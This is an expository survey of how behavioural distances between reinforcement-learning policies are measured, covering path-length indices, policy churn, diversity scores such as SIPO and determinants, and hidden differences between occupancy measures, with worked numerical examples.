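| A2C (no limit) | 61.8 | 29.4 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

Kanervisto and colleagues report that a looser limit goes with a greater total distance, especially in tasks with more state variables. The LunarLander results fit this well. In Acrobot and CartPole, the total hardly changes once the clip ratio reaches 0.2. In BipedalWalker and Pendulum, however, the total is about twice as large with the tightest limit as with the usual one. Perhaps the agents with the tightest limit learned so slowly that their behaviour had not settled when training ended.

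A2C travels furthest in three tasks, but in Acrobot and CartPole it travels less than PPO at the usual clip ratio. The two algorithms trained for the same number of steps only in BipedalWalker and Pendulum. A2C had a fifth as many steps as PPO in LunarLander, half as many in Acrobot and five times as many in CartPole. In BipedalWalker, PPO with its limit almost removed comes close to A2C, and the gap is smaller than either standard deviation (21 for PPO and 17 for A2C). This supports the idea that the limit, rather than some other difference between the algorithms, keeps PPO's total low there.

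"Distance travelled" is also a slightly misleading name, because the supervector distance is squared and the total is therefore a sum of squared steps. A policy that moves 4 units in one step gets a total of 16, while one that moves the same 4 units in four steps of 1 gets a total of 4. A tighter limit can thus lower the total just by dividing the same path into more even steps. Taking the square root of each distance before adding would give an ordinary path length.

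They also correlated each checkpoint's average return with the distance to the next checkpoint. PPO agents usually change less as they get better. At a clip ratio of 0.2, the correlation is −0.73 in BipedalWalker, between −0.34 and −0.56 in LunarLander, Acrobot and Pendulum, and close to zero in CartPole. This pattern is not general, because the correlation for A2C is positive in three of the five tasks, at 0.40 in LunarLander and 0.20 in Acrobot and Pendulum.

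Some of these correlations could come from the training schedule. In BipedalWalker, A2C's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, falls to zero over the run, and this alone could explain why the agent changes less later. PPO's learning rate in BipedalWalker is constant, so its correlation of −0.73 needs another explanation. The simplest is that the algorithm has less to correct once the policy walks well.

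### Effort of Sequential Learning and Optimal Movement Ratio

A total distance does not show whether the agent was getting anywhere. Nkhumise and colleagues therefore compare the path with its end point, using Wasserstein distances between occupancy measures. They published the work in a journal as *Studying Exploration in RL* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2025). Let ρₖ be the occupancy measure after k updates and ρ_N the one at the end of training. Their first index, the Effort of Sequential Learning, is the length of the path divided by the direct distance:

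effort = Σₖ W(ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁) / W(ρ₀, ρ_N).

The path ratio is 1 if the policy moves straight to its final form, and larger if it takes detours. It is the same ratio that rose and fell with the number of recorded episodes in the discussion of noise.

The second index, the Optimal Movement Ratio, is the share of the path's length that belongs to updates which bring the policy closer to the final one:

movement ratio = Σ W(ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁) over approaching updates / Σ W(ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁) over all updates.

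For a small example, suppose each policy sends the agent to one square of a corridor and keeps it there, and the successive policies choose squares 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4. If we ignore the actions and the time spent getting there, the path looks like this:

| Update | Move | Length | Distance left to the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
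| 4 | 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The path has length 6 and the direct distance is 4, so the effort is 1.5. Every update except the second brings the policy closer, so the movement ratio is 5/6, or 0.83.

On a straight line like this one, the two indices carry the same information. If the policy moves a total of F towards its end point and B away from it, then F − B is the direct distance and F + B is the path length. It follows that

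movement ratio = ½ × (1 + 1/effort).

Real policies can also move sideways, so the formula may not hold for them. For example, an update of length 10 counts as 10 units of approach even if it reduces the remaining distance by only 0.01.

### Results in the grid worlds

Nkhumise and colleagues trained several algorithms 40 times each in a five-by-five grid, where the agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner. The reward depends on the agent's distance from the goal. The moves and the tested policies are deterministic, so a single episode records a policy's visits exactly and there is no noise floor.

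Three of the algorithms are versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. One always tries a random action instead of the one with the highest value, one never does, and one does so often at first and then less and less. PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) draws a plausible model of the environment at random and follows the best plan for it. UCRL2 follows the best plan for the most favourable model consistent with its data.

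| Algorithm | Effort | Movement ratio | Movement ratio from the straight-line formula | Updates to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, always random | 6.27 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 672 |
| Q-learning, less and less random | 8.10 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 389 |
| SAC | 9.26 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1,480 |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 226 |
| Q-learning, never random | 15.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 176 |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 34 |
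| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 61 |

The straight-line formula, applied to the average effort, predicts every movement ratio to within 0.05. The movement ratio therefore adds little to the effort in this experiment. Any long, winding path produces a ratio close to one half, so such a ratio does not mean that half of the agent's learning was useful.

Effort also rises with the difficulty of the task. When only the goal gave a positive reward, effort rose from 9 to 28 for SAC, from 23 to 73 for PSRL, from 47 to 73 for UCRL2 and from 12 to 137 for DQN. For a version of Q-learning tested on five grids, effort was lowest on the small grid with frequent rewards and highest on a 15-by-15 grid with sparse ones. In another test, Nkhumise and colleagues changed only the setting that controls how much UCRL2 explores. Effort fell from 47.8 at the most exploratory setting to 36.4 at the least. This is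 a cleaner comparison than the one between algorithms because the update rule stays the same.

### Why random Q-learning has the lowest effort

The agent that always acts at random has the lowest effort in the table, yet it needs 672 updates, while PSRL needs 34. Its random behaviour never changes, so the path must be that of its greedy policy, which would always choose the action with the highest learned value. Each step of experience changes one entry in the agent's table of values, and most of these changes leave the greedy route across the grid as it was. Such updates move the policy a distance of zero, so they add nothing to the effort.

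Dividing the effort by the number of updates gives the average distance an agent moves per update. This is about 1% of the direct distance for random Q-learning and 68% for PSRL. PSRL draws a new model for every episode and may plan a completely different route from it, so its long path reflects large jumps between complete plans, many of which turn out to be wrong.

Effort therefore measures detours, not time. An algorithm whose policy stays the same for a long time and then moves straight to a good one has an effort of 1. Someone who needs to limit the number of training steps would care more about the length of that delay.

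The number of updates is not a fair measure of time either. Q-learning updates after every step, so its 672 updates take 672 steps. PSRL updates once per episode, and an episode takes at least 8 steps, the length of the shortest route, and at most 40, so its 34 updates take between about 270 and 1,360 steps. Random Q-learning may therefore have needed no more experience than PSRL.

The rule for deciding when an algorithm has converged also treats PSRL and Q-learning differently. Nkhumise and colleagues ended the path once the policy had earned the highest possible return for five updates in a row. Those updates are five new plans for PSRL but five steps for Q-learning, during which the greedy policy will often not change. A policy that happens to earn the highest return early can satisfy the rule, ending the path before later policy changes could lengthen it.

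### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Nkhumise and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), another algorithm for continuous actions, five times each. SAC had an effort of 1,619 (standard deviation 189), and DDPG had an effort of 1,881 (standard deviation 500). With five runs each, this difference is too small to show that SAC takes the more direct path. Both needed about 23,000 updates and had a movement ratio of 0.50.

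They also recalculated the movement ratio from each update to the end of the path. It stayed near 0.5 for most of training and rose sharply towards the end, with the rise starting earlier for SAC than for DDPG. They conclude that the updates are purely exploratory at first and only turn towards the optimal policy shortly before convergence.

Part of such a rise is automatic, because the last steps of any path must lead to its end point. For a random walk on a line with n steps left, the effort of the remaining path is about √n. With 2,300 updates left, a tenth of the run, the effort is about 48 and the movement ratio is only 0.51. A random walk would therefore not produce a sharp rise with that many updates left. Steady progress along a very winding path also gives a ratio near 0.5, so such a ratio earlier in the run does not show that the updates were aimless.

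### What else affects the indices

When the environment is random, the noise described earlier adds up along the path, and Nkhumise and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the number of updates. The direct distance in the denominator includes noise from only one comparison.

In a grid with random moves, the noise from using few episodes per policy affects some algorithms more than others. The average step length is approximately the effort multiplied by the direct distance and divided by the number of updates. For SAC, it falls from 0.85 with six episodes per policy to 0.22 with 500. For PSRL, it is 3.6 with six episodes and 3.7 with 500, because its real steps are so large that the noise hardly matters.

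Saving checkpoints less often reduces the noise but can hide detours. In the corridor example, keeping only the first, third and fifth policies gives a path through squares 0, 1 and 4. Its length is 4, and the effort and movement ratio are both 1, so the measurements no longer show the agent's detour. Effort is hard to interpret without knowing the spacing of the checkpoints, and a comparison between algorithms should use checkpoints separated by equal amounts of experience.

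The indices also assume that training leads toward a single optimal policy. In the five-by-five grid there are 70 shortest routes from corner to corner, all optimal. Suppose an agent first learns most of a route along the edge and then settles on one along the diagonal. The indices may count its progress toward the edge route as movement in the wrong direction, even though it was learning to solve the task. Measuring the distance to the nearest optimal policy would avoid this, but it requires knowing all the optimal policies, which is feasible in a small grid but not for a robot.

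Nor is the final policy always optimal. If it is not, the true effort η, measured with the optimal policy as the end point, may differ from the measured effort η′. Nkhumise and colleagues prove that

(η − η′)/η ≤ 2 × W(final, optimal)/W(first, final).

If the final policy is 0.5 from the optimal policy and 5 from the first policy, the measured effort is at most 20% below the true effort. The inequality does not limit how far the measured effort may be above the true effort. Using the inequality also requires the distance to the optimal policy, which is unknown when the inequality would be needed.

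In the grid with random moves, many runs never reached an optimal policy, and the main results exclude them. DQN's effort of 458 comes from the 24% of its runs that succeeded, while the failed runs averaged 1,971. Nkhumise and colleagues argue that failed runs still rank the algorithms in the same order as successful ones. This holds with six episodes per policy, but with one episode SAC and DQN swap places.

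How often the last policy is the best one is a question that Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, examined for PPO. They trained 30 agents on each of seven simulated control tasks and estimated the return of the policies along the way from 500 episodes each. They then measured how far the current policy had fallen below the best one so far:

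degradation = (best return − current return) / (best return − reference).

The reference is the average return of all policies so far, or the current return if that is lower. Degradation is 0 if the current policy is the best yet, and 1 if it is no better than average. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 in a version of LunarLander to 0.44 in Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

The last policy was usually still close to the best in return. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided training into three phases, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. On a scale from the worst return seen so far (0) to the best (1), the last policy's median was at least 0.75 in 20 of them. But policies with similar returns can still differ on the two indices, which depend on the states an agent visits and not on its return. Testing policies on a few extra episodes during training, and using the best of them as the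 end point, would at least keep the end point from depending on exactly when training stopped. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that choosing a policy this way beat taking the last one in about two thirds of comparisons.

### Policy churn

Some of the movement along a training path seems to serve no purpose. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied algorithms that estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate. It measured the share of states in which the preferred action changed after a single update. For such policies, this share equals the average total variation distance between the actions before and after the update, so it is an action-based distance.

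On 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in an average of about 9% of states for a version of DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but DQN took about one. Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, DQN changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

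The changes continue after learning has finished. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped changing and its play was arguably optimal, each update still altered the preferred action in about 5% of states. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn, because most of the change may be unnecessary.

The researchers looked for the source of churn by removing possible causes. Churn remained when they froze the stream of experience, so it does not come mainly from the agent's changing data. It also remained when they replaced the algorithm's shifting targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they let only a linear function keep learning, instead of the deep network. They attribute churn to noisy updates to a deep network, which alter its output in every state, including those outside the current batch of data. When several actions have nearly equal values, a small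 disturbance is enough to change which value is highest.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis to algorithms with separate value and policy networks. Updating either network also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. Each network's changed outputs then influence the next update of the other, so the two kinds of churn can reinforce each other and bias learning.

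Churn can make any index based on path length very large. Measured in actions, DQN's path has a length of about a million, while the direct distance between its first and last policies cannot exceed 1. Its effort, the ratio of the two, would therefore be at least about a million. Schaul and colleagues point out that such totals depend on how finely one divides training into updates. The spacing of checkpoints creates the same problem.

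These figures do not show how much the agent's state visits change. At a discount of 0.99, an average action distance of 0.1 is far too large for the bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* to rule out any amount of change in those visits. Some changes in action, such as pressing a direction while falling, do not affect where the agent goes, and others take it to the same result by a different route.

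Indirect evidence suggests that churn does change which states an agent visits. DQN normally takes a random action sometimes to gather varied experience. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions, and the agent still learned well in many games. In another version, they reduced churn by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions and replacing that copy only every 120,000 frames. When they did both, performance collapsed in most games. The changing policy must therefore have been taking the agent to states that a fixed policy would have missed. Refreshing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so much less change would have been enough.

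## What do the distances show about the diversity of a set of policies?

Distances between checkpoints show how one agent changes during training. The same distance measures can show whether the finished agents from several runs behave alike, or whether an algorithm meant to produce different agents succeeds. In both cases, people usually want one number to describe the whole set of policies.

### Differences nobody asked for

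Agents can differ a great deal even when only the random seed changes. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested two base algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds per task. One was SAC with layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. The other, MAD-SAC, also trains its value estimates on data from a learned model of the environment. Both earned high returns, but the KL divergence between the actions of different runs was very large.

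The researchers average this divergence over the states that the trained policies visit, pooled across runs. Policies therefore count as consistent if they act alike in every state that any of them visits, even if they would act differently elsewhere. The drawback is that each algorithm is scored on the states its own policies visit, so two algorithms are scored on different states.

To reduce the divergence, their method, QED (Q-value expectile disagreement), controls how random the actions are. In the theory behind it, an agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). A higher temperature α makes the choice more random. If the estimates of two runs differ by at most Δ in some state, the exponents differ by at most Δ/α, and so do the logarithms of the two sums that normalise the probabilities. The log-ratio between the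 two policies is then at most 2Δ/α, and so is their KL divergence. Setting α to Δ/κ keeps the divergence to at most 2κ.

A training run can't access the estimates of other runs, so QED instead uses the gap between the two value networks that many algorithms already train side by side. It makes actions more random where the two networks disagree, and this randomness falls as their estimates converge.

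QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting, returns did not fall. The strictest setting brought the divergence close to 1 but lowered returns by roughly 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC. Stricter settings also reduced the variation in MAD-SAC's returns by up to 50%. This did not happen with SAC, because some of its runs became unstable and failed to learn, so more similar behaviour does not guarantee more similar returns.

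Part of the drop in divergence could come from the randomness of the policies' actions. If two policies draw their actions from Gaussians with the same standard deviation, increasing that standard deviation tenfold without changing the means cuts their KL divergence a hundredfold. The researchers therefore also measured the Euclidean distance between the policies' actions over 100-step episodes with MAD-SAC, and this fell considerably too.

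Even a divergence of 1 per step adds up to roughly 100 over 100 steps, so an observer who knew both policies could easily tell which one produced an episode.

The researchers leave open when such differences are worth removing. Someone adjusting a reward function wants to know that a change in behaviour came from the new reward and not from the seed, though a person who needs a backup plan may prefer agents that solve the task in several ways.

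### From pairwise distances to one score

A set of M policies has M(M − 1)/2 pairwise distances. The simplest diversity score is their mean. Another is their minimum, the distance between the two most similar policies.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) measure diversity with a determinant instead, in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by its actions in a sample of states, and convert the distance d between two descriptions into a similarity, for example exp(−d²/(2l²)), where l is a width that the designer chooses. For M policies, the similarities form an M × M matrix K with ones on the diagonal, and the score is det K. For two policies with similarity k, this is 1 − k². In general, K contains the inner products of M vectors of length 1, and det K is the squared volume of the solid that these vectors span. If two policies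 are identical, their vectors coincide, so the solid is flat and the determinant is zero.

Their small example has policies that make two moves, each coded as −1 for left, 0 for down or 1 for right. Five policies earn the highest reward: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). On a plane, these are the corners of a square and its centre. Now replace the centre with a second copy of (1, 1). With l = 1, the scores are:

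| Set | Mean distance | Minimum distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners and the centre | 1.93 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| Four corners, one of them twice | 2.05 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing a policy at the centre of the set with a duplicate of one at a corner can raise the mean distance, even though the set then has one fewer distinct policy. This happens because the centre is fairly close to all the other policies, while a corner is far from most of them. An algorithm that maximises the mean would therefore select the set with the duplicate. In larger sets, it can gather the policies into a few tight clusters and raise the mean just by moving the clusters apart.

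The minimum and the determinant both fall to zero when the set contains the duplicate, so neither measures how much diversity remains. A hundred policies with a single duplicate score zero, as do a hundred copies of one policy. The determinant also depends strongly on the width l. With l = 3 instead of 1, the five different policies score 0.0002.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also say that the determinant is low when the policies' descriptions are all combinations of a few basic ones. This is true if the similarity is an inner product of the descriptions, but not necessarily if it is the exponential formula above. The five policies in the example all lie in a plane and still score 0.54.

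Some diversity scores change with the number of policies, which makes it hard to compare sets of different sizes. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) want a score for teams of robots that meets two requirements. It should not depend on the number of agents when all pairs are equally far apart, and it should fall as more agents behave alike. They use the mean of the pairwise distances between the agents' actions. This mean meets both requirements when every two different behaviours are the same distance apart, because it is then proportional to the share of pairs that differ. When the distances are unequal, it can fail the second requirement, as the square with a duplicated corner shows. The determinant fails the first. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 for two agents, 0.5 for three and 0.01 for ten.

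The best score therefore depends on the purpose. The mean suits questions about typical differences, such as how much the random seed matters. If every policy in a pool should add something, the minimum is easier to interpret than the determinant because it is the distance between two particular policies, and one can examine both.

### Novelty search in a trap

One reason to seek diversity is to find better solutions. An evolution strategy, which shifts a policy's parameters towards those of altered copies that do well, can get stuck if every small change lowers the return. Novelty search also rewards a policy for being far from other policies.

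Kanervisto and colleagues tested this with a point that moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses its direction at each step. It earns reward for moving up, but a trap blocks the direct route. To get around the trap, the point must first move sideways and slightly down, which reduces its reward. A point that stays in the trap earns 0.65, while the best solution earns 3.7. They trained three sets of parameters together, recorded five episodes to describe each policy, and repeated the experiment ten times.

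Novelty search escaped the trap with policy supervectors and with a single Gaussian fitted to the visited states. Using only the final position gave slightly but not significantly better results. This is unsurprising, because moving away from earlier end points is a good way out of this trap. The experiment shows that a general record of visited states can replace a hand-picked description, but it does not show that the more elaborate supervectors improve on a single Gaussian.

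Parker-Holder and colleagues used a similar task, in which a wall separates a point from its goal. Their version of novelty search described policies by their actions in 20 random states and rewarded the mean distance, but it never got past the wall. Their algorithm DvD (diversity via determinants) described policies in the same way and solved the task with all ten seeds. The determinant may not be the only reason, because DvD also updates all the policies jointly and adjusts the weight on diversity during training. We also can't conclude that novelty search needs states instead of actions, because the two experiments differ in other ways.

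Seeking diversity can also hurt performance. On four standard control tasks with little room for different solutions, the same version of novelty search failed to learn. It often did well at first, then abandoned good behaviour because that behaviour was no longer new. DvD did only slightly worse than training on the return alone. It chooses between diversity weights of 0 and 0.5, and learns to favour the one that has more often been followed by a rise in reward. Fixing the weight at 0.5 lowered performance.

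### SIPO and its football strategies

Fu and colleagues require every two policies to be at least a distance δ apart and maximise the policies' returns under that constraint. Training all M policies together means satisfying M(M − 1)/2 constraints at once. Their algorithm, SIPO (state-based intrinsic-reward policy optimization), instead trains one policy at a time and keeps each new policy away from those it has already found.

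Training policies one at a time could exclude good solutions, because an early policy may be too close to two good ones and rule both out. Fu and colleagues prove that halving the required distance makes up for this, provided that the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose the best set of M policies that are all at least δ apart is compared with the policies found by a sequential method that requires only δ/2. Each policy the method finds can rule out at most one member of the best set, since two members within δ/2 of the same policy would be less than δ from each other. When the method looks for its third policy, at most two members are ruled out, so at least one of the top three is still available. The third policy's return is therefore at least that of the third-best member. The same argument works at every position, so the total return is at least as high as that of the best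 set.

The proof assumes that each search finds the best available policy, which real training does not guarantee. However, in a navigation task with five landmarks, the sequential method found an average of 4.5, while joint training found 2.2.

SIPO gives the agent extra reward at each step for being in a state far from those that earlier policies visited. One version measures this distance with a Gaussian kernel. The other trains a neural network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to an earlier policy's, while limiting how much the scores of nearby states can differ. The largest possible gap between the average scores under this limit equals the Wasserstein distance, by a duality theorem. The algorithm raises the weight of the extra reward if the new policy is too close to an earlier one, and lowers it otherwise.

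The main test was a simulated football game. Fu and colleagues counted how many different ball-passing routes each set of policies used, which gives a standard separate from the distance that SIPO maximises. These are averages over three repetitions:

| Scenario | Policies trained | SIPO, Wasserstein | SIPO, kernel | SIPO with an action-based bonus | MMD between visited states | New seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
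| Three against one | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Corner | 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Three against one | 10 | 5.7 | 4.3 | – | 3.7 | – |

The column for the action-based bonus gives the cleanest comparison of states with actions, because only the bonus differs. The state-based bonus does better in all three scenarios, most clearly in the corner scenario. Fu and colleagues explain that several actions in this game have the same effect, so an agent can earn an action-based bonus without changing how the team plays.

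With only three repetitions and standard deviations of up to 0.8, small differences in the table mean little. Retraining with new seeds is also a strong baseline when the set is small. In the easiest scenario, it found 2.7 of the four strategies even though nothing pushed the policies to differ. The most impressive result, 5.7 of ten strategies, has no retraining baseline for comparison.

That result also means that about four of the ten policies repeated a passing route, even though SIPO pushed each one towards new states. Fu and colleagues estimated the entropy of all the states a set visited, which measures how widely the visits are spread, but found that it could not capture the finer differences in passing.

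### Does a new behaviour make a new strategy?

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a new policy in a game can differ from existing ones. Behavioural diversity is the divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and those of the existing policies. Response diversity is the difference between their payoffs against a range of opponents.

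The response diversity of a new policy is the squared distance from its list of payoffs to the nearest mixture of the existing policies' lists. In rock-paper-scissors, against opponents who always play rock, paper and scissors in that order, the lists are (0, −1, 1) for rock, (1, 0, −1) for paper and (−1, 1, 0) for scissors. If a player already has rock and paper, the nearest mixture to scissors is half of each, (0.5, −0.5, 0), so scissors scores 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A new policy that tosses a coin between rock and paper has that same mixture as its list, so it scores zero because the player could already do this by mixing its existing policies.

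The coin-tossing policy still differs from both rock and paper in its occupancy measure. A player who waves an arm before playing rock would also visit new states without getting new results. Conversely, two players could make the same movements until the last instant and then play different hands.

Liu and colleagues tested each kind of diversity as a bonus in an algorithm that builds a pool of policies by training each new one against a mixture of opponents. In the test game, each player picks a point on a plane with several humps. Good play stays near the humps and uses all of them equally, because the choices beat one another in a cycle. They judged the pools by exploitability and population effectivity. Exploitability is how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best replies, so lower is better. Population effectivity is the payoff that the best mixture of a player's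 pool can guarantee, so higher is better.

| Bonus | Population effectivity, weakest opponent | Population effectivity, strongest opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.402 | −0.125 | 0.132 |
| Response diversity | 0.404 | −0.124 | 0.138 |
| Behavioural diversity | 0.402 | −0.126 | 0.411 |
| Both | 0.405 | −0.122 | 0.133 |

Behavioural diversity alone did not improve population effectivity and tripled exploitability, probably because a point far from every hump is new but weak.

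The rise in exploitability may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues point out that exploitability measures the weakness of the mixture a player settles on, which depends on the opponent's pool. If one player has rock, paper and scissors and the other has only rock, the first player's best mixture is pure paper. An opponent could exploit that with scissors, even though the first player's pool is perfect. Population effectivity avoids this problem, and by that measure behavioural diversity made almost no difference. Using both bonuses gave the highest value in four of five comparisons, but the gains were very small.

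This game also has only one step, so the divergence between occupancy measures reduces to a divergence between actions. The table is evidence that different behaviour can be useless, but it does not test visits to different states over time. Liu and colleagues also used the two bonuses together in full football matches of 3,000 steps, and the resulting policies won 60% of their games on average against policies from other methods.

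Policies for tasks without opponents can be tested in a similar way by scoring them on more than one reward. Parker-Holder and colleagues rewarded simulated animals for running either forwards or backwards, then checked whether a set of three policies included a good one for each direction. The sets produced by DvD did. A policy that runs backwards visits different states from one that runs forwards and does something the other cannot, so these sets have both kinds of diversity. When a task has only one reward and at most one opponent, a difference in visited states shows that the agents do different things, but whether this counts as a different strategy depends on what the designer needs the set for.

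### A profile instead of a single score

Rodriquez and Ghawaly (2026), in *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment*, report three measures side by side. They evolved teams of three small spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to control one agent together. The measures are:

- the determinant, computed from the members' actions in 1,000 shared states;
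- the share of those states in which two members choose different actions, averaged over the pairs;
- the squared MMD between the members' occupancy measures, with each member controlling the agent alone.

The experiments varied how members earn credit and how the team decides. Under shared credit, every member gets the team's score, while under marginal credit, each gets the amount by which the team's score would fall without that member. The team decides either by combining all the members' outputs or by letting the most confident member choose. Each combination was run 50 times on each of three tasks.

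On CartPole, marginal credit raised disagreement, the determinant and MMD when the members' outputs were combined. When the most confident member chose the action, marginal credit raised disagreement from 0.38 to 0.49, but the determinant rose only slightly, from 0.083 to 0.096, and the rise in MMD was not statistically significant. The median return was between 495 and 498 in all four conditions, so the returns barely reflect these differences.

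A team with near-duplicate members can have high average disagreement but a low determinant. If two of three members always act alike and the third always does the opposite, two of the three pairs disagree everywhere. The average disagreement is then 0.67, the highest possible with three members and two actions, but the determinant is zero because two members are identical.

Rodriquez and Ghawaly treat the MMD as secondary evidence. Evolution selected the members for what they added to a team, so letting one control the agent alone mostly shows how it behaves, or fails, in conditions it did not evolve for. In a team, the states a member encounters also depend on its partners, so it is hard to define a separate visitation distribution for each member.

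They also warn that members may visit different states that don't matter for the task, and that none of the three measures identifies a member's role. To look for roles, they examined which member was in control at each moment. In one Mountain Car team, two members rocked the car back and forth to build momentum, and the third drove it up the hill. This is the study's clearest evidence of a division of labour, but it comes from watching a selected team, not from the scores.

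### Counting the answers of language models

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also worry about losing diversity, but they usually track answers instead of distances between states. A common measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others has a pass@k of 50% for every k. If a model instead has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every question, its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@32 is about 97% (1 − 0.9³²).

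Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked this loss of diversity during training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics questions and rewarded correct final answers. Training samples many answers to each question, so they compared it with sampling the same number from the original model. The model in training solved new questions faster at first, but it then slowed down and eventually had solved fewer of the training questions than the original model.

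The model's answers also became less varied on questions it had not yet solved. This is surprising because a question gives the model no signal about which answers to prefer if all its attempts are wrong. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Policy churn involves a similar side effect, in which an update based on some states changes a network's output in others.

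Song and colleagues added a bonus for answers that had rarely come up in training. Counting answers was practical because even the original model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. Models did better on new questions when training also penalised common answers, or answers repeated within a batch.

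Counting answers and comparing visited states both describe a policy by what it produces when it runs, not by its parameters. Both require many samples and a decision about which answers or states count as the same. Song and colleagues treat mathematically equivalent answers as the same, even if the reasoning behind them differs, which is like describing a robot only by its final position. Counting answers also has no ground metric, so it treats a near miss as being as different from the correct answer as a wild guess.

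The number of distinct answers measures the spread within one model, while a behavioural distance compares two policies. A new wrong answer increases the number of distinct answers but leaves pass@k unchanged. Similarly, a policy can visit new states without getting any new results.

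## Which differences stay hidden even when the distance is measured perfectly?

Many of the difficulties so far come from having too few episodes or a poor ground metric. Even with unlimited episodes and a metric that everyone accepts, the distance between two agents can be zero when they behave quite differently, or large when they do the same job equally well.

### Direction of travel

Suppose ten squares form a ring, and each episode begins on a square chosen at random. One agent always moves clockwise and another anticlockwise. At every step, each agent is equally likely to be on any square, so both have a visitation distribution of 0.1 per square. The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero. The Wasserstein distance is also zero under any ground metric, because there is no probability to move.

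The zero distance depends on the random start. If every episode begins on the same square and the discount is 0.9, the clockwise agent's distribution puts more weight on the squares just clockwise of the start, and the total variation distance is about 0.19. But if episodes last ten steps and all steps count equally, each agent visits each square exactly once, and the distance is zero again.

The occupancy measure separates the two agents completely. The clockwise agent's measure puts 0.1 on each square paired with "clockwise", and the other agent's puts 0.1 on each square paired with "anticlockwise", so the total variation distance is 1. If the agents have different sets of actions, one can record each square and the next one, or include velocity in the state. All these records cover a single step, so they can still miss differences that take several steps to appear.

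### Order and memory

Two more agents on the ring move differently but have identical occupancy measures. The touring agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode and keeps moving in the direction it picked, while the wandering agent tosses a coin at every step. Both spend a tenth of their time on each square and move clockwise half of the time there, so each pair of square and direction has a share of 0.05 for both agents.

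The touring agent sees the whole ring in 9 steps, while the wandering agent needs 45 on average. When the wandering agent first reaches its k-th square, counting the start, the squares it has seen form an unbroken stretch, and it stands at one end. From there, a random walk takes k steps on average to leave the stretch and reach a new square. The total is therefore 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The wandering agent sees the whole ring in 9 steps only if all its moves go the same way, which happens in one episode out of 256.

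An agent's average return is a weighted sum over its occupancy measure, so these two agents have the same average return under any reward that depends only on states and actions. The spread of their returns may still differ. For example, if each clockwise move earns 1 and episodes last nine moves, the touring agent scores either 9 or 0, while the wandering agent usually scores between 3 and 6.

The touring agent needs memory, because its next move depends on the direction it picked earlier. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone. With a discount below 1, every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, namely

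π̃(a | s) = ρ(s, a)/d(s).

The proof is short when there are finitely many states and actions. It starts from the earlier equation for the share of a state, with ρ(s, a) in place of d(s) × π(a | s):

d(s′) = (1 − γ) × μ(s′) + γ × Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

This holds for agents with memory too, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Replacing ρ(s, a) with d(s) × π̃(a | s) gives the equation that the visitation distribution of π̃ must satisfy. That equation has only one solution, because the difference between any two solutions is at most γ times its own size and so must be zero. So π̃ has the visitation distribution d and the occupancy measure ρ. For the touring agent, π̃ gives each direction a probability of 0.05/0.1 = ½, which is the wandering agent's policy.

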